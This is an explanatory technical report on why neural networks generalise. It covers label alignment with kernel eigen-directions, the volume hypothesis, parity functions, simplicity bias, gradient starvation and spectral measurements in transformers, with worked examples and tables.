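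ReLU networks should not be affected by this, because multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a constant scales its output by the same constant, leaving the relative sizes of the features unchanged. Yet test accuracy still fell as σ increased, though by less. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. With squared error, large initial outputs make up most of the difference that training has to fit, and the labels contribute little. They argue that enlarging the labels in proportion would remove the problem, as would raising the temperature of a softmax (the function that turns outputs into class probabilities), which divides the outputs by a constant.

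They also measured the similarity between gradients of examples from the same class, which is much like the coherence that Chatterjee studied. This similarity and test accuracy both fell as σ rose. A related measure, computed from the hidden layer, was higher for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones, and lower when the labels were shuffled. These are correlations, and the relation broke down at very small σ, which fits the finding of Yeom and colleagues that feature learning can go too far.

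### Guessing weights at random

In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed that gradient descent is not needed for generalisation. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that generalise badly. Any reasonable method of fitting the data would then probably find weights that generalise well. They tested this with guess-and-check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. They reported test accuracy on a par with gradient descent.

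Many weight settings compute the same function, and random networks tend to compute simple functions, so a simple target has a relatively high probability p of coming up in one draw. Guess-and-check, which draws random networks until one fits every training example, then tries about 1/p functions before it succeeds. The chance that a wrong function fits every example falls exponentially with the size of the training set. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the standard bound for finite classes gives an error below 10% with 99% probability after about 740 examples. The bound depends on p, not on the search method. This is a thought experiment, since the search would take about 10³⁰ draws.

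*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) used "poisoning" to produce minima that fit the training data but generalise poorly, and found that they had much smaller volumes than ordinary minima. The paper concludes that this can explain why training never ends in them. However, many small minima could together take up more space than a few large ones, so comparing individual minima is not enough to establish this explanation.

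Suppose we guess the weights of a linear model by drawing them from independent standard normal distributions and keeping only the draws that fit the labels almost exactly. The draws we keep consist of the minimum-norm solution plus a random part orthogonal to all the training rows. Gradient descent that starts from weights drawn from the same normal distributions ends with the same distribution of solutions, because it never changes the orthogonal part. So in a linear model, the whole advantage of gradient descent over guessing comes from starting near zero.

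In the toy table of canary, salmon, oak and rose, with animals labelled +1 and plants −1, the minimum-norm model outputs ⅔ for a dog. Guess-and-check also gives ⅔ on average, but with a variance of 8/21, so it calls the dog a plant about 14% of the time. The features give both methods the same preference, and starting from small weights helps further by removing the random part.

### Replies to the volume hypothesis

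Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent. They traced the earlier agreement between the two methods to the initialisation and the normalisation of the loss. But they could only study two-class problems with up to 32 training examples, because guessing takes too long with more.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 examples by using the Wang–Landau algorithm instead of guessing. This method from statistical physics estimates how many states of a system have a given energy. Here the states were networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and the algorithm estimated how many of them reached each combination of training and test accuracy. For the basic network, the table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted every training image,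 and the accuracy after gradient training.

| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: trained | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%. A typical network that fits 600 training images without using gradients classifies most test images correctly, so the architecture explains much of the generalisation. Gradient training still scored 5 to 14 percentage points higher at 600 images across three architectures.

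Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The gap in percentage points mostly does shrink, but the ratio of the errors does not shrink consistently. With the basic architecture on MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, while on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The deeper and the wider architecture show the same difference between the two datasets. The trained networks also used Adam with a method for binary weights, so the experiment does not isolate plain gradient descent.

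### Width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results both for and against gradient descent as the explanation of generalisation in matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, and its test error is measured on combinations of entries that the measurements do not determine.

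As the layers get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data, and the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent normal variables, so knowing the measured combinations gives no information about the others. With two linear layers, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix, so guessing is provably worse in that case.

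Increasing depth has the opposite effect. When the product of many random matrices is rescaled to have norm 1, it is nearly always close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the others. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so a guess that fits the measurements is probably close to it. The probability of failure falls as 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

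They confirmed both trends in simulations with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements. Guessing got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with an activation function similar to the ReLU.

The theorems hold under narrow conditions. The width result is for a fixed tolerance on the training error and does not exclude better results with a much smaller tolerance. It also depends on the task. Each column of the matrix is the network's output on a separate input, and these inputs are orthogonal, so a wide random network's outputs on them are unrelated. Photographs overlap, and a wide random network gives similar outputs for similar photographs, so fitting some of them constrains its outputs on the rest. The failure therefore doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. The depth result relies on the architecture's bias towards rank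 one matching a rank-one target, and this advantage would be lost with a target of higher rank.

Defenders of the volume hypothesis have shown that architecture and data can produce much of the accuracy without gradients. This is compatible with label alignment, because a wide network's kernel matrix comes from its architecture and inputs, so networks found by guessing weights also favour the matrix's directions with large eigenvalues. Critics have shown that gradient training from a small initialisation improves generalisation, at least on small datasets and in matrix factorisation. The optimiser experiments narrow down the source of this improvement. In linear models, the gain at interpolation comes from the solution that training selects, and in networks with several layers the order of learning can also matter. No experiment has yet separated these contributions in a network of the size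 that people deploy.

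## Tasks that depend on small directions

Most of the tasks measured so far agree with premise 2, but the mathematics doesn't require labels to lie along large singular directions. If they lie along small ones, the theory predicts that training will be slow and the model will do poorly on new data. If only a small part of the label vector lies along small directions, the model can have a good average score and still be wrong about whatever that part distinguishes.

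### Parity functions

Suppose a room has 30 switches, and an unknown three of them control the lamp. Flipping any one of the three toggles the lamp, regardless of the other switches. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) uses this example to introduce parity functions. If we write +1 and −1 for the positions of a switch and the states of the lamp, the lamp's state is the product of the three switch positions. In general, k of d switches control the lamp, and each training example gives a random setting of all d switches and the resulting state of the lamp.

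Consider a kernel in which the similarity of x and x′ depends only on their dot product, as it does for fully connected networks on these inputs. Let z be the vector of products z_j = x_jx′_j. The dot product is the sum of the z_j, so the similarity is a function g(z) that stays the same if we reorder the entries of z. Write χ(x) for the product of some chosen set of k entries of x. Since χ(x′) = χ(x)χ(z),

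average over x′ of g(z)χ(x′) = χ(x) · average over z of g(z)χ(z).

The average on the right is the same number for every x, so χ is an eigenfunction and that number is its eigenvalue. Reordering z doesn't change the average, so every set of k switches has the same eigenvalue. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves this for the kernels of multilayer networks.

The eigenvalues of a kernel add up to the average similarity of an input with itself, which we can scale to 1. Thirty switches contain 4,060 sets of three, so each of these parities has an eigenvalue of at most 1/4,060. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives an eigenvalue of order d^(−k) for a parity of k switches, so a kernel model needs on the order of d^k examples to learn it. The kernel for the network of Arora and colleagues has no odd powers beyond the first. Even powers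 produce only parities of an even number of switches, so the eigenvalue is exactly zero for odd k above 1.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that, with any kernel, a kernel model needs at least (1 − ε)N training examples to guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every one of N target functions that are uncorrelated with one another and have a mean square of 1. A kernel model trained on n examples outputs a weighted sum of n functions, one per training input, and these functions do not depend on the labels. Such sums can capture at most n of the targets' total mean square of N, so the squared error averaged over the targets is at least 1 − n/N. The bound holds even if someone picks the training inputs in advance instead of drawing them at random.

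A kernel designed for one parity could learn it from few examples. But if a kernel treats all switches alike and the inputs are random, its expected error is the same for every parity of a given size, so the bound applies to each one. The table shows the bound for 30 switches and an error of 10%. The last column gives the number of random examples needed to identify the right switches with 99% probability. This number is small because each example has a 50% chance of ruling out any given wrong set of switches.

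| Switches that matter | Sets of that size | Examples a kernel needs | Examples that identify the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| 2 | 435 | 392 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 3,654 | 19 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 128,256 | 24 |
| 10 | 30,045,015 | 27 million | 32 |

So the data contain the answer long before a kernel model can use it. Without a ridge, the recovered fractions add up to n in the average-case formula, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that the sum is exactly n for any kernel, any training set and any complete set of uncorrelated targets. A kernel that learns some functions better must therefore learn others worse. In a small experiment with ten points on a circle, the sum was also close to n for wide networks.

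### What feature learning changes

These limits do not apply to a network that changes its features in response to the labels. A network can easily represent a parity. Four ReLU units can compute the product of two numbers a and b that are each +1 or −1, because that product equals (|a + b| − |a − b|)/2. *A Function-Space Dichotomy* combines such products in a tree, so a network with about log₂ k layers and a number of units proportional to k represents the whole parity.

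Finding the right weights is harder. For a parity of two or more switches, the average of y_ix_i is zero for every switch, including the relevant ones, so the sum Σ y_ix_i, which dominates the first gradient step, contains only sampling noise. The remaining signal comes from small differences between examples in the slope of the activation function. According to *Pareto Frontiers*, the samples look like random noise until the learner has found the relevant switches.

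The number of examples a network needs depends on the training method. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) surveys the guarantees. One result for stochastic gradient descent on a network of constant width requires on the order of d^(k+1) examples, and another requires on the order of d^(k−1) when k is at least 2. Mean-field Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the weights during training, requires on the order of d. With 30 switches, three of which matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds come to 810,000, 900 and 30 examples, compared with 27,000 for a kernel. So feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but the guarantees for ordinary training do not always beat the kernel.

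When a network does learn the parity, its kernel changes. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that once the hidden units align with the relevant switches, the hidden layer's kernel gains an eigenvalue far larger than the rest. The labels then lie along a large direction that started as one of thousands of equally small ones.

The relevant switches are easier to find when the inputs have more structure. If three relevant switches all have the same position in half of the examples and are random in the rest, then the average of y_ix_i is ½ for each of them and 0 for the others, so the first gradient step reveals them. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that networks can learn parities with small error on structured inputs of a related kind, and cites earlier work in which methods without feature learning did worse.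 Natural data are rarely as unstructured as uniformly random switches, so parities are an example of what can go wrong with fixed features rather than a typical case.

### A strong cue and a weak cause

A training set can contain a cue that happens to accompany the true cause of the label. If the cue occupies a larger direction than the cause, gradient descent fits the cue first. This hurts predictions under distribution shift, when new examples come from a different source in which the cue is unreliable.

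*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. Colour works for most photographs but fails for polar bears, while shape nearly always works. Suppose the colour feature is +1 or −1, and the shape feature always has the correct sign but a size of only 0.1. If colour has the correct sign in 90% of a large training set, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance are 1.006 and 0.0036, a ratio of about 280. The table shows gradient descent on mean squared error with a step size of 0.5.

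| Colour correct in training | Steps | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Output for an animal of misleading colour, times its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.13 | 8.34 | 0.70 |
| 90% | converged | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | converged | 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.98 |

After 10 steps the model is right on 90% of the training examples. On a new collection where colour indicates the right label only 10% of the time, it is right on 10%. It first classifies animals with misleading colours correctly at about step 326. Early stopping, which protects against label noise, would therefore leave the model relying on colour.

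If colour always predicts the label correctly in training, training for more steps does not help. Colour and shape then form the same pattern over the training examples, so Φ has only one singular direction and the labels lie entirely along it. The minimum-norm solution divides the output between the two features in proportion to their variances, which gives colour 99% of it. Premises 1 and 2 hold here, but premise 3 fails because the new examples do not follow the training pattern. The regulariser in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* would not help either, because it penalises outputs along the small directions of the new data, and shape is one of them.

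Shah and colleagues tested how strong this preference is in neural networks. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as the feature allows. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. One class paired the digit 0 with automobiles and the other paired 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their outputs, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

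They also proved a version of this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its inputs have one feature that separates the classes with a single threshold, one "slab" feature that is 0 for one class and −1 or +1 for the other, and many noise features. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the threshold feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly as √d. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the label-weighted sum of the slab feature averages zero, as it does for each switch in a parity, so the first steps hardly change the weights on it.

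The preference can also lower accuracy without any distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on data in which a simple feature predicted 95% of the labels and several complex features each predicted all of them. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy using only the simple feature. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100%. Ensembles and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) did not solve the problem.

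These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used semi-synthetic data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. Shah and colleagues did not measure singular directions, so their experiments do not test the link to the spectrum. The link is plausible because kernels usually give a single threshold a larger eigenvalue than several alternating bands.

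### Gradient starvation

Under a logistic loss, learning one singular direction can slow the learning of others, because an example contributes less to the gradient as its margin m, the output times the label, grows. The example's weight is 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when m is 0, to 0.007 when m is 5. Once a strong feature has brought m to 5 on most examples, those examples contribute about 75 times less than they did at the start to learning any other feature they contain.

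*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of it for linearised networks trained on logistic loss with a penalty on squared weights. When two features share some examples, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two features with a small overlap, and the paper supports the wider claim with experiments.

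One experiment coloured MNIST images red or green. The label was whether the digit was below 5, but 25% of the labels were wrong, so a model that recognised every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Penalty on squared outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |
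| Standard, images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Replacing the usual penalty on weights with a penalty on outputs removes the singular values from the training equations in the linearised analysis, much as inverting the curvature did for squared error. The network still learned the colour cue, with the same 9.4% accuracy as the standard network on blank coloured images, but when an image also contained a digit, the digit mostly determined the output. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test data, so the result shows that the penalty can work, not that someone without such data would find the right setting.

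*Gradient Starvation* also conjectures that the effect helps when training and test examples come from the same source, because it stops networks from fitting weak patterns that may be noise. Removing the preference for strong features therefore does not always help. In the bright-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, removing the preference helped or hurt depending on how bright the pixel was.

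### Rare classes and fine distinctions

A direction has a large singular value if many examples share it, so the directions for rare classes have small ones. Suppose the similarity of two different examples is 0.5 within a class and 0 between classes. A class with 5,000 examples then contributes an eigenvalue of 2,500.5 to the kernel matrix, and one with 50 examples contributes 25.5. Gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to fit the rare class to the same degree.

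In the average-case formula, a model recovers half of a pattern when nλ equals the effective ridge κ. For a class with n_c examples and a within-class similarity of 0.5, nλ is about n_c/2. If κ is 10, the model therefore needs about 20 examples to recover half of the class's pattern, however small its share of the dataset. Collecting more data of every kind eventually brings rare classes above this threshold.

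Fine distinctions have small eigenvalues even if both classes are common. If a dataset has 100 photographs of each of two dog breeds, with a similarity of 0.9 within a breed and 0.8 between breeds, the pattern that all 200 photographs share has an eigenvalue of 170.1, and the pattern that separates the breeds has one of 10.1. Gradient descent therefore learns that the animals are dogs about 17 times faster than it learns which breed they are.

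Gradient starvation adds to the disadvantage. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* analyses a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction of the examples have a second. Once the network detects the common feature, it correctly classifies the examples that also contain the rare feature, so their gradients shrink before the network has learned it.

*Gradient Starvation* shows the result on CelebA, a dataset of 162,000 celebrity photographs, where a ResNet-50 had to tell blond from dark hair. Most blond people in the training set are women, and blond men make up 0.85% of the images. With standard training, accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men. A variant of the output penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

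Measures of label alignment can miss such a group entirely. With ±1 labels, the blond men account for 0.85% of the squared label length, and the count k(0.1) leaves out up to 1%. The labels could therefore appear almost perfectly aligned even if the kept directions carried no information about this group.

### Networks that solve physical equations

Researchers also train networks to replace numerical solvers in physics. These networks usually reproduce the smooth parts of a solution well and the rapidly varying parts badly, a tendency called spectral bias. The usual explanation is that each frequency has its own learning rate, which is lower for high frequencies. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, found that this explanation is correct for only some architectures.

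One experiment used the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f, on a grid of 128 points. The model had to predict the solution u from the forcing f, which was a sum of 128 sine waves. The kth wave, with strength σ_k in f, has strength of about σ_k/(πk)² in u, so the solution is much smoother than the forcing. The training data were either "smooth", with σ_k = 1/k², or "white", with the same strength at every frequency.

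For a single-matrix model, the derivation from the start of this report applies with the forcing covariance as the kernel. The error along the kth wave decays at a rate proportional to σ_k². With smooth forcing, the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. With white forcing, all waves take equally long. The equation damps high frequencies in both cases, so the order of learning depends on the training data rather than the physics.

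Ainslie and colleagues then trained five models with Adam for 12,000 steps under each of the two kinds of forcing. Near the end of training, they analysed the kernel of Adam's actual update, including its rescaling of each parameter. In eight of the ten cases, the loss stopped improving before reaching the limits of numerical precision, and in all eight most of the remaining error lay along directions with small eigenvalues. For a dense nonlinear network with white forcing, 60% of the squared error lay along directions in which each step reduces the error by less than one part in 100,000. At that rate, halving the error would take about 70,000 steps.

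In dense networks, however, each of these directions is a mix of many sine waves, not a high frequency. The remaining error is therefore about equally large at every frequency, and the high-frequency errors all stop falling at about the same step. The relative error still grows with frequency because the true solution shrinks. With smooth forcing, the dense nonlinear network had a typical error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ at each frequency. The solution's strength at wave number k is about 0.1/k⁴, which falls below this error at about the seventh wave. Above that frequency, the network's output is mostly error, even though it learned no frequency more slowly than another.

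Fourier neural operators, by contrast, process each frequency with separate weights. For a linear one with smooth forcing, the kernel's eigenvectors are sine waves, and the usual explanation is correct.

The slow directions of the dense nonlinear network also depend on interactions between training examples. When Ainslie and colleagues removed the kernel entries that link different examples, the slow directions that held the error disappeared. This study covers one simple equation, but it suggests that equating small directions with high frequencies, or with any other intuitive notion of complexity, is risky without computing the kernel.

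### Measuring where a large network is learning

A language model's tangent kernel has a row for every output at every token, so it is too large to compute in full. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure, without building the kernel, which of its eigenvalues currently drive the fall in loss.

Let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For squared error, g is proportional to the remaining error. A small gradient step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient with respect to the weights, which equals Σ λ_i(u_iᵀg)². Nikolaou and colleagues split this sum into three factors:

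squared gradient length = ‖g‖² · Σ λ_i · spectral position.

The spectral position is the average of the eigenvalues, each divided by their sum and weighted by the share of ‖g‖² along its direction. It lies between 0 and 1. It can be found by division from the other three quantities, which need only ordinary gradients and per-example gradient sizes. In practice, the calculation uses two different batches, and the overhead was between 27% and 39% of training.

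In the worked example with kernel eigenvalues 100 and 1, the spectral position starts at 0.98 if 99% of the squared label length lies along the large direction. After ten steps, the model has fitted that direction almost completely, nearly all the remaining error lies along the small one, and the spectral position is 0.01. A low value therefore means that the model has fitted the large directions. When training on squared error starts from zero output, the initial spectral position equals kernel-target alignment times a factor that is smaller when the eigenvalues are more evenly spread.

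Nikolaou and colleagues trained transformers with the Llama 2 architecture on two tasks. Eight models, with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, predicted the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. Seven models, with 0.1 million to 12.5 million parameters, predicted the next pixel in CIFAR-5M images. Each model saw the data once. In both tasks the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in the smaller models but kept falling in the larger ones, which reached lower values and had lower losses. Vision transformers that classified CIFAR-5M images showed the same pattern, which Nikolaou and colleagues call greater spectral reach.

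A wider network can also change its features at a different rate, which might have caused the difference between sizes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore repeated the image classification with muP, which scales weights and learning rates to keep the strength of feature learning the same at every width. Larger models still reached lower spectral positions.

They also trained only the last layer, once on random features and once on features from a fully trained model. The trained features allowed a lower spectral position at every size and on both tasks. When all layers trained, the sum of the eigenvalues grew, which made up for roughly a factor of ten of the slowdown from learning along small directions. The sum stayed constant with frozen random features. Feature learning therefore seems to help models make progress on weak patterns, although Yeom and colleagues found that too much of it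 can lower test accuracy.

The evidence is stronger for the change during training than for the comparison between sizes. Multiplying the spectral position by the sum of the eigenvalues gives the average eigenvalue that drives learning. This average also fell during training, so the spectral position did not fall only because the sum grew. But the spectral position also falls when the eigenvalues are spread more evenly or over more directions, even if the model is not learning further down the ranking. This could explain a lower value in a larger model. In the one direct check, which used a small part of the kernel of a model with 3.8 million parameters, the error had moved moderately towards the smaller eigenvalues after training.

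A low spectral position may also result from low loss rather than cause it, because any model that has fitted the large directions has only small ones left. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the mechanism would require experiments that change the spectral position directly. Their measure also describes a plain gradient step, but they trained with a version of Adam. Ainslie and colleagues did include Adam's rescaling in their kernel.

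### Early gains and late gains

Label alignment explains the early part of learning, which takes few steps. Suppose the squared label component along the ith direction is proportional to i^(−1.5), and the eigenvalues fall at the same rate. The first 100 directions then account for about 92% of the squared label length, and the next 9,900 for about 7%. Gradient descent on fixed features needs 1,000 times as many steps to fit the 10,000th direction as to fit the 100th. Reducing the remaining error by a factor of ten requires fitting about 100 times as many directions.

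Such labels satisfy premise 2 by any commonly used measure, yet nearly all of the difference between a good model and a better one lies in the small directions. This fits what Nikolaou and colleagues found for larger models, and it means that a preference for large directions cannot by itself explain why bigger models trained on more data keep improving. To improve, they must learn along small directions, and what they learn there must generalise to new examples.

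In these experiments, the test loss followed power laws in model size similar to those of the training loss, so the late gains were not memorisation. This agrees with the average-case formula, in which small directions become worth fitting as the data grow.
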